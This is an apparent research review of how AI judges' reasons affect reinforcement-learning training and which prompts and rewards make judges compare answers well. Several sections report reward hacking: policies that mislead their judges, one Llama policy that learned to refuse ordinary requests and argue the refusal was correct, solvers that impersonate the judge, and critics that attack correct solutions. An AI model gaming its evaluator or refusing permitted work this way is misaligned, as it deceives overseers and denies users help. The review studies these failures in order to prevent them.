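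A project could test all this by randomly assigning annotators to write reasons before the score, after it, or not at all, and comparing their labels with those of a panel that had much more time. As in studies of choice blindness, it could also occasionally show annotators their own score reversed and ask them to explain it. If many defended the answer they had rejected, a fluent justification would be poor evidence that a label was sound.

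## If the verdict is right, do bad reasons matter?

A policy trained on a judge's verdicts never receives the rationales. In the experiments of Lai and colleagues, the policy earned +1 if the judge preferred its answer to a reference answer from another model, and −1 if not. Two judges that gave the same verdict on every pair would train the policy identically, so a sceptic could argue that one-sided reasons do no harm as long as the verdicts are right.

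But training changes the policy's answers, so the judge soon has to judge pairs unlike those in its test set. Its reasons may help predict those verdicts. The judge that preferred the consoling reply for its bullet points was right about that pair. But if bullet points really drove its verdict, it would also prefer a cold reply with bullet points to a kind one without them. Suppose that only the better answer has bullet points in 75% of test pairs, and only the worse one does in the rest. A judge that looks only for bullet points scores 75%, about what real judges score on HelpSteer3. Once the policy learns to put bullet points in every answer, this judge will prefer its answers to any reference answer without them, however bad the policy's advice is.

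This follows only if the stated reason drove the verdict, and judges' rationales often leave out what influenced their decisions. We need experiments to find out whether judges with bad reasons train worse policies.

### Equal accuracy, different policies

Lai and colleagues trained the same policy, Qwen3-8B, with each of two judges, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B. The two judges were almost equally accurate on HelpSteer3, but 59.0% of RRM-32B's right verdicts came with wrong reasons (spurious correctness), compared with 40.0% of Qwen3-14B's. The other two test sets showed the same pattern.

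The policy's reward rose steadily with both judges. The researchers tested the policy at intervals on general chat, science and mathematics, coding, and following instructions. Its average score on these tests kept improving with Qwen3-14B as the judge but collapsed with RRM-32B.

Verdict accuracy didn't predict which judge would train the better policy. But the judges also differ in size and training, so this doesn't show that bad reasons caused the collapse. Qwen3-14B comes from the same family as the policy, and RRM-32B might have had a weakness, unrelated to its reasons, that the policy could exploit.

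Lai and colleagues then looked for a pattern across more judges. They correlated each policy's average score with two measures of its judge. One was verdict accuracy, and the other was the share of all pairs on which the judge had both the right verdict and the right reason. The second was a far better predictor. However, the published correlations seem to cover only seven judges, and RRM-32B, with its accurate verdicts and failed policy, has a large effect on them. Recalculating from the scores printed for the other six gives a different picture:

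| Test set | Accuracy, all judges | Accuracy, without RRM-32B | Right verdict and reason, all judges | Right verdict and reason, without RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 0.37 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.38 | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| PPE-Preference | 0.22 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.92 |

Right reasons still predict better than verdict accuracy on every test set, but verdict accuracy no longer looks like a poor predictor. With six judges, all of these correlations are imprecise.

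Comparing judges that began as the same model avoids some of these problems. The untrained policy averaged 53.9 across eight benchmarks, and training with each judge raised it as follows:

| Judge | Verdict accuracy (HelpSteer3) | Spurious correctness (HelpSteer3) | Policy's average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, untrained | 72.9% | 45.8% | 58.1 |
| 8B, rewarded for verdicts | 72.9% | 44.6% | 57.6 |
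| 8B, rewarded for verdicts and reasons | 73.1% | 34.6% | 59.7 |
| 14B, untrained | 74.1% | 40.0% | 59.1 |
| 14B, rewarded for verdicts | 75.5% | 46.9% | 59.4 |
| 14B, rewarded for verdicts and reasons | 76.3% | 29.2% | 61.7 |

The two trained 8B judges come closest to a fair test. Their verdict accuracy was almost equal on all three test sets, but the judge also rewarded for its reasons had much lower spurious correctness, and its policy scored 2.1 points higher on average. That policy did better on six benchmarks and worse on two. About a third of its advantage came from one set of 30 math problems, so a few lucky answers could have made a real difference.

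The results for the 14B judges give some support to the view that bad reasons don't matter. Training on verdicts alone made the judge's reasons worse, yet the policy trained with it scored 0.3 points higher on average than the one trained with the original judge. The judge's verdicts had become a little more accurate, which may have compensated for its worse reasons. Lai and colleagues give no margins of error for these averages, and so small a difference is probably noise.

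### Better reasons or better verdicts?

Wang and colleagues ran a similar test with their own pair of judges, one rewarded only for verdicts and the other for reasons too. They used each to train a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, then scored the results on Arena Hard v2, a benchmark on which an AI judge compares a model's answers with those of a fixed rival. The brackets give the confidence intervals:

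| Policy | Hard prompts | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| Before training with a judge | 12.61% (11.0 to 13.9) | 41.12% (38.8 to 43.3) |
| Judge rewarded for verdicts | 19.10% (17.5 to 20.9) | 62.00% (60.3 to 63.6) |
| Judge rewarded for verdicts and reasons | 21.22% (19.6 to 23.4) | 69.08% (67.5 to 71.0) |

The intervals for the two judges overlap on hard prompts, so the gain there could be chance, but they are well separated on creative writing. Intervals like these usually reflect the choice of test questions, not random variation between training runs, so repeating the training could still change the gap.

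The judge with the worse reasons still produced about three quarters of the improvement that the other judge did, on both kinds of prompt. This is evidence against the view that bad reasons ruin a policy.

Wang and colleagues suggest that creative writing gained more because its prompts often contain requirements that are easy to overlook, such as a word limit or an element the story must include. A policy that ignores these can still score well if its judge doesn't check them. This is plausible, but the judge rewarded for reasons also gave more accurate verdicts (82.0% on JudgeBench, compared with 75.7% for the other judge), and that could explain the better policy.

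That would support the sceptic's claim that only verdicts reach the policy. But it would give developers little justification for ignoring reasons, because rewarding good reasons improved the verdicts.

### Policies that learn to mislead

A policy can also raise its Arena Hard score by misleading the benchmark's AI judge. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when small judges are used to train other models, and found a policy that did this.

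One large model, gpt-oss-120b, served as the standard of truth. It labelled the examples used to train smaller Qwen3 judges, and it later scored the policies trained using those judges. Some of the small judges scored each answer from 0 to 9 immediately. Others had learned to imitate the large model's reasoning, and reasoned before giving a score.

Policies learned to exploit the judges that didn't reason. They got almost full marks from these judges while their scores from gpt-oss-120b fell. This happened with judges of every size from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, although larger judges generally took longer to exploit.

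Policies trained with the 4B and 8B reasoning judges scored well with both the small judge and gpt-oss-120b. The outputs of one policy, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, showed that it had learned to decline ordinary requests and add text that convinced the judge that declining was correct. It did this consistently across 100 examples. On the creative-writing part of Arena Hard, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, this policy scored 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%.

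Asking the judge to compare two answers didn't prevent this. A policy trained with a pairwise reasoning judge scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, also by misleading the benchmark's judge, GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 tended to accept requirements invented in the policy's answer as the user's own, then mark down the rival answer for not meeting them. A judge misled this way could look for faults in both answers and write a detailed comparison, but still be judging them against requirements the user never set.

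Nothing suggests that the policies of Wang and colleagues or Lai and colleagues used such tricks. But both teams relied partly on benchmarks scored by AI judges, and a higher score on those benchmarks isn't enough to show that the writing improved.

In a comparison that bears more directly on outcome-only training, Liu and colleagues trained some reasoning judges by reinforcement learning alone. They rewarded these judges for final scores close to gpt-oss-120b's, without first having them imitate its reasoning. On the test set, a 4B judge trained this way agreed with gpt-oss-120b nearly as closely as a 4B judge that had first imitated it (85.1 compared with 85.9, where 100 would be perfect). Yet policies exploited the judge trained by reinforcement learning alone much as they had exploited the judges that didn't reason. A 14B judge that gave scores without reasoning first had even higher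 agreement, 87.8, and policies exploited it too.

Two judges can therefore do equally well on a test set and train very different policies, as RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B did. It's less clear that the judge with imitated reasoning was better in any useful sense. It may have copied the large model's blind spots along with its reasoning, so tricks a policy learned from training against the small judge also worked on the large one. Liu and colleagues varied how judges learned to reason but didn't grade the reasons, so the experiment can't show that one-sided or mistaken reasons caused the difference between the policies.

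### Letting someone argue the other side

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (August 2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a different remedy, which gives the judge an opposing argument and leaves the judge unchanged. They trained a Gemini model on competition-style mathematics problems, with a smaller Gemini model as the judge. The researchers knew the correct answers but did not use them in the judge's rewards, so they could see when the model they were training was fooling the judge.

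In the ordinary version, the policy wrote a solution and the judge decided whether its final answer was right. In the debate version, the same policy also played a critic and attacked the solution before the judge ruled. The judge voted eight times on each problem, so if six votes favoured the solution, the solver earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

Without a critic, the solver's accuracy peaked and then fell while its reward kept rising. The solver learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or the critic, and about 90% of its solutions contained them 30% of the way through training. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial, even though the judge was not being trained. A solver can therefore make a judge's reasons worse by changing only what the judge reads.

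With a critic, accuracy levelled off instead of falling. It peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a policy trained on the true answers. Debate therefore recovered about 45% of the gap:

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) = 0.45

The two-point gain is small, and the researchers acknowledge that their statistics overstate its certainty because they counted several attempts at the same problem as independent. The stable accuracy is more useful, because a developer who lacks the true answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and so doesn't know when to stop training.

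The critic learned from its reward to attack correct solutions, even when instructed to confirm them. Without a word limit, it won almost every debate by writing at length, so the researchers limited critiques to 50–150 words. In a post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare the ideal critic to a defence lawyer who argues one side as strongly as possible. They concede that the actual critic often resorted to capital letters and demands that the judge rule its way. One-sided argument did less damage here because the judge saw arguments from both sides.

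Showing the judge two solutions didn't help in a preliminary test by Kenton and colleagues. When the judge picked the better of two, the policy learned to exploit it faster than when the judge saw one solution at a time. The judge was choosing on grounds other than correctness. A second solution gives the judge something to compare but, unlike a critic, doesn't point out the first one's mistakes.

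All of this concerns mathematics, where a good critic can point to a definite error. The researchers warn that judges may find it much harder to tell persuasive arguments from sound ones when no answer is provably right.

### What one-sided explanations do to readers

People also read rationales, such as a developer deciding whether to trust a judge. The closest evidence on how one-sided rationales affect these readers comes from people reading explanations of single answers or factual claims, which is simpler than checking a comparison.

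Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave people eight difficult science and mathematics problems with an AI's answers, half of them wrong. The participants had finished high school but mostly couldn't solve the problems, and they earned a bonus for each answer they correctly accepted or rejected. Some saw only the answer, some also saw an argument for it, and some saw arguments for and against it. The published figures imply these results:

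| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% | 47.3% |
| Argument for it | 75% | 58% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 40.9% |

The one-sided argument made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. When they saw both sides, they accepted fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones. By the measure in the last column, a one-sided argument was still better than none. Each group had only 25 people, who together made about 100 judgments of wrong answers, so the difference between 58% and 47% could be due to chance.

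*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) also found that explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, but that people relied less on wrong answers when the explanation was visibly inconsistent. A judge that never mentions the losing answer has fewer chances to contradict itself, so a one-sided rationale may make people more likely to trust a wrong verdict.

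Experiments on debate allow a stricter test because they compare hearing two opposing advocates with hearing only one, who argues for the wrong side half the time. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people about unfamiliar scientific and technological topics before and after they heard from AI advocates. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, but went from 51.3% to 48.8% after an exchange with one advocate. The debate group started below 50%, so some of its rise might have happened even if people had just guessed again. Among AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that fall could be chance.

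A single advocate can also make people surer of a mistake. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people with mainstream views on COVID-19 became significantly more confident after hearing one advocate, even when they were wrong both before and after. Stronger advocates may make this worse. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which judges agreed more often with stronger single advocates, and so became less accurate.

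*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared explanations of an AI's verdict on a claim with explanations of the AI's uncertainty, and found no detectable difference in people's trust or confidence. This suggests that admitting doubt may not be enough to make readers more careful, although explaining uncertainty isn't quite the same as arguing for the other side.

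*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) found that two-sided explanations made people more accurate when the one-sided explanation was wrong, but somewhat less accurate when it was right. People who read both sides had to decide which to believe, and the AI could argue convincingly for a false claim. Two-sided explanations also did not significantly improve on showing people relevant passages to read for themselves. For someone checking a pairwise verdict, the equivalent would be the passages from both answers on which the verdict depends.

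## Can a prompt make a judge compare?

The simplest way to get relevant passages from both answers is to ask the judge for them. A prompt controls what the judge has to write before its verdict and what it can read while it decides. Asking the judge to write more makes its comparison easier to check, but often improves accuracy only a little. Removing the answers before the judge decides tends to make its verdicts worse.

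### A plain request

One of the prompts Jeong and colleagues tested instructs the judge to begin "by comparing the two responses", give a short explanation, and then choose. The judge can read the user's request and both answers throughout. This is the explain-first prompt that slightly lowered most judges' accuracy on ordinary chat pairs.

A judge can also compare two answers by the wrong standard. In one pair, a user asked for an example of artificial intelligence. One answer listed many uses of AI, and the other described a robotic vacuum cleaner that maps a room. GPT-3.5 Turbo explained that the vacuum cleaner was a good example but lacked the other answer's depth and variety, so it chose the list. People preferred the vacuum cleaner because the user had asked for one example. The judge's explanation avoided one-sided praise by contrasting both answers on the same quality, but that quality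 wasn't what the user wanted.

Jeong and colleagues also tried a prompt with headings for the pros and cons of each answer. On the adversarial pairs, where the worse answer looks good, this raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy from 36.1% to 40.1%. The same model reached 52.4% when it scored each answer separately.

### A form with room for both answers

Singh (2026), in *Evidence Lock Before Commitment*, compared an ordinary prompt with a more detailed form, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 as judges. The ordinary prompt was "Compare the answers. Explain your reasoning and select A, B, or tie." The form had fields for exact evidence from A and from B, the criteria, the decisive criterion, a comparison and the verdict. For the basil answers, a judge might quote "on the counter" from A and "put it in the fridge" from B, list temperature and moisture as criteria, name temperature as the decisive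 one, and pick A. The judge filled in the whole form in one reply, with the request and both answers still in view.

The form hardly changed how often the judges agreed with human preferences. Claude agreed on 76.0% of pairs with the form and 75.3% without it, and GPT-5 on 75.6% and 75.8%. Both differences are small enough to be chance. The form also didn't seem to help Claude find the criterion that mattered most to people. Another model checked Claude's explanations and found that criterion in 72.1% of them with the form and 73.4% without it. Claude also wrote 46% more text with the form.

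These results show that extra fields add little when a strong judge is already comparing. They don't show that comparing is useless, because the ordinary prompt also told the judges to compare the answers and had a field for the decisive criterion.

Results are similar for judges that grade one answer at a time. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, tested ten reasoning models and found that prompt design rarely affected accuracy. But detailed prompts reduced leniency, or how readily a judge accepted an answer as correct, by 28.9 percentage points. Leniency matters less in a pairwise judgment, since a judge that becomes equally strict with both answers can still pick the same winner.

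Weaker judges may gain more from guidance. When Jayarao and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B either a list of criteria or seven worked examples, its accuracy on their hard chat pairs rose from 60% to 69%. A reference answer from a stronger model raised it to 70%, and letting the judge reason first raised it to 79%. On safety, however, criteria helped more than reasoning, raising accuracy from 84% to 95%, while reasoning raised it only to 88%. The safety criteria described what a good refusal looks like and warned against refusing harmless requests, which a judge can't easily work out from the two answers alone.

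Some forms require a judge to cite both answers before it can prefer one. In a prompt from *LLM-as-an-Improver* (2026), a judge compares two candidate solutions on a single requirement. It must cite at least one piece of evidence from each to prefer one, and otherwise must declare a tie. Software can check that both citations are there. A rule like this could cause trouble when the deciding fault is an omission. In the video-game example, answer B left out a section, so the judge would have no text to quote as evidence of that fault.

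A form also leaves the judge to decide how much each difference counts. *JudgeProfile* (2026) reports a human study in which pairs of raters agreed about individual attributes of the answers in 1,003 of 1,087 comparisons (92%), but about the overall winner in only 246 of 396 (62%). The researchers had classed 21 of the study's 23 cases as disagreements, so the gap is probably smaller for ordinary pairs. Still, two judges could fill in the evidence fields identically and choose different winners.

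### Analysing each answer separately

Jeong and colleagues designed a method called PrePair to stop one answer's attractive features from affecting how a judge reads the other. It takes three calls to the model:

1. The judge reads the request and answer A, and writes a short explanation of A's quality, including any serious faults.
2. The judge does the same for answer B, without seeing A or the first explanation.
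3. The judge reads both explanations and picks a winner.

This helped most of the judges on the adversarial pairs, but not on the ordinary ones:

| Judge | Adversarial, direct verdict | Adversarial, PrePair | Ordinary, direct verdict | Ordinary, PrePair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 36.1% | 54.2% | 60.7% | 61.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 68.0% | 78.1% | 67.2% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4 | 77.7% | 80.9% | 67.9% | 65.3% |
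| GPT-4o | 85.9% | 86.2% | 69.4% | 69.5% |

Two other judges, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama-3.1-8B, gained 13 and 22 points on the adversarial pairs. Jeong and colleagues report an average improvement of 24.48% across the six judges, measured relative to each judge's starting score. In absolute terms, the average gain was about 11 percentage points, and GPT-4o got only one more of the 319 pairs right. PrePair therefore mostly helped judges that did poorly on these pairs without it.

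In another version, the judge saw both answers while writing a separate explanation of each. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored only 37.6% this way, compared with 54.2% with PrePair. Separate headings evidently aren't enough, and the judge may have to write each explanation without seeing the other answer.

However, the printed prompts also differ in what the final call included. In the adversarial test, PrePair's final call included the request and both answers as well as the explanations, while the other version's included only the explanations. PrePair's final call also included only the explanations on the ordinary pairs, where PrePair brought little or no gain. Access to the answers could therefore account for part of PrePair's advantage.

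PrePair did worse in a later test. In *Backbone-Adaptive Evidence Routing for Robust Pairwise LLM Judging*, Li, Peng and Xu (2026) tested two 8-billion-parameter judges, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on four sets of answer pairs. PrePair was less accurate than direct comparison in seven of the eight combinations of judge and test, by 3 to 20 points. Some of that loss may come from formatting, because the researchers counted unreadable replies as errors. Such replies were probably common, since a prompt based on criteria scored as low as 25%, where guessing would get 50%. None of the eight existing methods was best for every judge and test. The researchers' own method, which chooses how to gather evidence for each combination, had the highest accuracy in all eight combinations. On JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct, reasoning step by step raised Qwen's accuracy from 58.5% to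 66.7% and lowered Llama's from 49.6% to 37.4%.

### Asking which answer is worse

Song, Zheng and Luo (2025), in *GRP*, made a much smaller change, which they call goal-reversed prompting. They asked the judge which answer was worse, then took the other as the winner. The rest of the prompt, including the request and both answers, stayed the same. In the main version, the judge first wrote its own answer to the request, checked both candidates against it, and then gave its verdict.

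Song and colleagues tested this on JudgeBench and credited a judge only if it was right in both orders. The table shows accuracy on 350 pairs written by GPT-4o, and the gain on another 270 pairs written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet:

| Judge | Asked for the better answer | Asked for the worse answer | Gain on the second set |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61.7% | 66.2% | 0.7 points |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 57.1% | 59.4% | 6.0 points |
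| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60.0% | 66.0% | 1.9 points |

All three judges improved on both sets. They also gained 4 to 5 points on the first set with a short prompt that didn't ask for reasoning. That is a good improvement for changing a few words, but its size is uncertain because the paper gives no margins of error. Gemini gained least on the first set and most on the second, which counts against the paper's suggestion that stronger judges benefit more. All three models date from 2024.

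Song and colleagues offer two explanations but tested neither. Finding one clear mistake may be easier than showing that an answer is good, or the question may counteract chatbots' tendency to be agreeable. The largest gain, 16 points for Claude on mathematics, fits the first explanation, since a mathematical answer can have a definite error. But GPT-4o did slightly worse on mathematics and gained most on knowledge questions. Some of the overall improvement came from verdicts changing less often when the answers were swapped, and the study doesn't separate this from better judgment.

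The study didn't examine the judges' reasons either. A judge looking for the worse answer might list the faults of one answer instead of praising the other. Single-sided praise would then become rarer, even though the judge compared the answers no more than before. Creative writing could also be a poor fit for this method, as Song and colleagues acknowledge, because a weaker poem may have no obvious mistake.

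### Proof-Before-Preference

Tapwal and colleagues designed Proof-Before-Preference to keep misleading labels from influencing a judge. The judge compares two summaries of a document in three steps:

1. It writes notes on each summary's accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. Each note has to quote or refer to a passage that supports it. The judge may not give a verdict yet.
2. The notes become fixed, or "locked". Using only these notes, the judge scores each summary from 0 to 5 on each criterion.
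3. It combines the scores, with equal weights unless told otherwise, ranks the summaries, and justifies the ranking by referring to the notes.

If *s*꜀ is a summary's score on criterion *c* and *w*꜀ is the weight of that criterion, the summary's total is

total = Σ꜀ *w*꜀ × *s*꜀

If all weights are 1, a summary that scores 5, 4, 4 and 5 gets 18 points, and so does one that scores 4, 5, 4 and 5. The judge would call this pair a tie, even if it would have named a winner when asked directly.

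Tapwal and colleagues compared this protocol with two others. One asked for a direct verdict and a brief explanation, and the other told the judge to evaluate the same four criteria before deciding. In one test, the labels attributed the first summary to a language model and the second to an older kind of program, although the same language model had written both. These are the verdicts on 1,000 pairs, given as wins for the summary labelled as a language model's, wins for the other, and ties:

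| Judge | Direct verdict | Criteria first | Proof-Before-Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 1,000 / 0 / 0 | 680 / 105 / 215 | 39 / 36 / 925 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 860 / 140 / 0 | 660 / 142 / 198 | 42 / 38 / 920 |
| Mistral-7B | 1,000 / 0 / 0 | 920 / 4 / 76 | 90 / 85 / 825 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 750 / 250 / 0 | 867 / 30 / 103 | 68 / 60 / 872 |
| Zephyr-7B | 1,000 / 0 / 0 | 805 / 67 / 128 | 51 / 54 / 895 |

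The judges that gave direct verdicts split almost evenly between the two unlabelled summaries. When labels were added, three of the five always chose the summary labelled as a language model's. Under Proof-Before-Preference, the labels made almost no difference.

Considering several criteria isn't enough to protect a judge from the influence of labels, as the middle column shows. Without labels, Gemma called 840 of these pairs ties after considering the four criteria. With labels, it called only 215 of them ties, and most of its other verdicts followed the label. The other four judges did much the same. The summaries and criteria hadn't changed, so the labels must have led the judges to see differences in quality.

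Two changes in style also had little effect on verdicts with Proof-Before-Preference. Padding one summary with redundant text raised its share of verdicts by 9 to 14 percentage points with criteria first, by 4 to 11 with direct verdicts, and by no more than 2 with Proof-Before-Preference. Making one summary sound more confident had similar effects. The results for swapped labels are harder to interpret because the paper describes their influence on direct verdicts as negligible in one place and strong in another.

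Much of this stability came from ties, which the protocol declared on 82% to 94% of pairs. That was reasonable for these summaries, since two people who checked 100 of the pairs called 94 and 92 of them ties. But a judge that always declared a tie would never be swayed by a label, and would also agree with each of them on more than 90% of those pairs. Tapwal and colleagues didn't test Proof-Before-Preference on pairs where people had chosen a winner, so their study can't show whether the protocol still recognises a better answer.

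### Taking the answers away

Singh tested locked evidence on pairs where people did prefer one answer, using 500 pairs each from HelpSteer3, FeedbackQA (rated answers to questions) and CoVal (preferences published by OpenAI). Two judges evaluated all 1,500 pairs in both orders under four protocols, for a total of 24,000 judgments. The protocols were the ordinary prompt, the structured form, and two that removed the answers before the verdict.

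In the evidence lock, the judge reads the request and both answers and records each answer's strengths, errors and relevant passages, but may not say which answer is better. A new call then receives only this record and gives the verdict. In the pointwise lock, the judge assesses each answer in a separate call, and a third call compares the two assessments. In both locks, the final call can't see the answers or the original request.

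| Protocol | Agreement with people, Claude | Agreement with people, GPT-5 | Verdict changes after a swap, Claude | Verdict changes after a swap, GPT-5 | Tokens per judgment, Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 75.3% | 75.8% | 11% | 8% | 1,279 |
| Structured form | 76.0% | 75.6% | 9% | 8% | 1,864 |
| Evidence lock | 71.7% | 70.0% | 19% | 16% | 4,183 |
| Pointwise lock | 67.3% | 69.2% | 19% | 13% | 6,825 |

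The fairest comparison is between the structured form and the evidence lock, since both require criteria and evidence from both answers. Compared with the form, the lock lowered agreement by 4.3 points for Claude (95% interval 2.8 to 5.7) and 5.6 points for GPT-5 (4.2 to 7.0). With the lock, the order of the answers also changed the verdict more often, by 9.5 points for Claude and 8.0 for GPT-5. Both locks did worse than the ordinary prompt for each judge on every dataset.

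Singh's explanation is that the record leaves out or distorts something the final call needs. Suppose the judge's notes on the basil answers record clear storage advice in both but leave out temperature. The judge could still notice the fridge if it had the answers in view, but not from the notes alone. Claude's explanations fit this account. They included the criterion that mattered most to people 72.1% of the time with the structured form, compared with 65.2% with the evidence lock and 62.1% with the pointwise lock.

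Both judges lost the least agreement on HelpSteer3, which had the longest answers, with a median of 3,128 characters per pair. GPT-5 lost the most on CoVal, which had the shortest, at 1,042 characters. If the notes failed mainly because they had to compress long answers, the loss should have been greatest where the answers were longest. The datasets also differ in other ways, but this suggests that lack of space isn't the only problem. The notes may miss things that are hard to list, such as tone or how well an answer suits the request.

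Other parts of the lock could also have lowered the scores. The lock adds a call, splits the work into stages and removes the request as well as the answers. Singh acknowledges that the experiment can't separate the effects of these changes. Each extra call also adds random variation. Singh ran each combination of pair, protocol, order and judge once, so nobody can tell how many of the changed verdicts were due to chance and how many to order.

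The scoring could also have lowered agreement. Judges were allowed to declare a tie, but every pair had a human-preferred winner, so a tie counted as a disagreement. If the locks made ties more common, as Proof-Before-Preference did, some of the lost agreement may reflect caution instead of wrong choices. The published results don't give the number of ties.

### Why the two studies differ

Tapwal and colleagues measured whether judges ignored something irrelevant, while Singh measured whether they agreed with people. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) proves that a judge's ability to ignore irrelevant changes doesn't limit its ability to detect relevant ones, or vice versa. In an extreme case, a judge that always declares a tie ignores every irrelevant change but also misses every relevant one. Locked notes could therefore keep labels from influencing a judge and still make it worse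 at finding the better answer.

Agreement with people is also an imperfect measure. In the same paper, methods blind to the quality being measured reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels in five public datasets. A judge can therefore agree with many human labels without assessing that quality.

The studies also used different judges and pairs. Tapwal and colleagues tested models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on summaries that were nearly equal in quality, where caution was usually right. Singh tested much stronger models that reasoned before replying, on pairs with a preferred answer. Having to write notes first may help a weak judge that invents differences, but a strong judge may already consider the evidence while reasoning, and so lose more when it can no longer read the answers.

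"Locking" also means different things in the two studies. The prompt that Tapwal and colleagues print tells the judge to use only the notes, but it also includes the document and both summaries, so the judge can still look at the summaries again. Singh's final call leaves out the answers, so the judge can't go back to them.

### Choosing a prompt

For a strong judge, the evidence favours keeping the request and both answers in view until the verdict. A structured form is worth the extra work if somebody will check the evidence, but these results give no reason to expect it to make verdicts more accurate. Developers can save the notes for later review without basing the final decision on them alone, as Singh recommends.

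If a judge might favour an answer because it is labelled as written by a language model, the simplest protection is to remove the label. Removing labels won't help with clues within the answers, such as length or a confident tone, so Proof-Before-Preference could still be useful there. Anyone who uses it should count ties separately and include some pairs with a clear winner, to check that the judge can still find one.

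Separate analysis is worth trying if a judge often picks attractive but wrong answers, and asking a judge to pick the worse answer is easy to test. The same prompt helped one small model and hurt another, so developers need to try it on their own judge with the kind of pairs it will evaluate.

Some systems instead use evidence to limit what the judge can decide. In *When the Judge Should Not Decide* (2026), the system first uses evidence to sort the candidate answers into levels, and the judge can only rank answers within the same level. It can't put an unsupported answer above a supported one. This kind of "evidence lock" limits the damage from a bad verdict without requiring the judge to give better reasons.

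None of these prompts guarantees that the evidence came before the preference. A judge may form an overall impression and then fill in every field to match it. This resembles the halo effect, in which a general impression of something affects ratings of its separate qualities. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) looked for this effect in 12 AI judges that scored essays on several traits. The differences between the judges' scores and those a statistical model expected were correlated across traits, at 0.26 on average. One group of trained human raters had correlations between 0 and 0.07, while another showed about as much of the halo effect as the AI judges.

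Judging one criterion at a time may reduce this effect, and *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses a separate call for each criterion for that reason. The judge never sees its scores on the other criteria, so it can't adjust one score to match another. But it still reads the same answers each time and could form the same overall impression.

Checking quotations doesn't solve this problem either, because a judge can choose accurate quotations to suit its verdict. A judge that already preferred the wrong basil answer could quote "on the counter" from A and "It will keep for a week" from B, then name storage time as the decisive criterion. Both quotations would be genuine and every field would be filled in, but the judge would still have picked the answer that recommends the fridge, where basil turns black.

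## Can a reward make a judge compare?

A prompt can make a judge quote both answers but can't make it choose the quotations that matter. Training can push a judge towards better choices, because a reward can depend on what the judge writes as well as on its verdict. Judges trained this way give more specific reasons than judges trained on verdicts alone, and they usually name the right winner somewhat more often. It is much less clear that the better reasons decide the verdict.

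### Paying for an expert's reasons

Wang and colleagues used the expert's list of points as an answer key. The judge lists its reasons in order of importance, and a grading model decides which of them match a point on the expert's list. The score is the list's average precision, a measure from research on search engines that favours lists with the useful items near the top:

score for reasons = (1/*n*) Σₖ *P*(*k*) × hit(*k*)

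Here *n* is the number of expert points, hit(*k*) is 1 if the judge's *k*th reason matches one of them and 0 otherwise, and *P*(*k*) is the share of the first *k* reasons that match. Suppose the expert made four points, and the judge's first, third and fourth reasons match three of them. The score is

(1 + 2/3 + 3/4) / 4 = 0.60

If the same three reasons had come third, fourth and fifth, after two that matched nothing, the score would be only 0.36.

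The full reward equals this score if the verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong, so the judge in the example earns either 0.60 or 0. A right verdict also earns 0 if none of its reasons match. Wang and colleagues included the verdict in the reward because a judge rewarded only for its reasons gave verdicts that contradicted them.

Multiplying the two scores also lets a judge learn from pairs it already gets right. Under outcome-only training, eight correct verdicts on one pair all receive the same reward, so the judge learns nothing from them. But if the multiplied reward is 0.60 for four of those judgments and 0.20 for the other four, the mean is 0.40 and the standard deviation is 0.20, so the better-argued judgments get an advantage of +1 and the others −1.

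The formula has a loophole. A reason that matches nothing lowers the score only if a matching reason comes after it, so adding reasons to the end of the list can't lower the score. If a tenth reason matched the expert's remaining point, it would add 0.10. Wang and colleagues didn't limit the length of the list during training, but they used a fixed length in their tests, so longer lists can't explain the results.

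### Fewer one-sided reasons

With this reward, single-sided praise fell to 0.05% of the judge's reasons, and 98.7% of its reasons referred to specific evidence. Rationale consistency on HelpSteer3 rose from 0.2505 to 0.3718, which means the judge recovered about 1.6 expert points per pair, up from 1.1 before training.

The new reward barely raised rationale consistency on creative writing, which the judge hadn't trained on, from 0.2385 to 0.2526. Outcome-only training had lowered it to 0.1677, so on unfamiliar material the new reward mostly prevented a decline.

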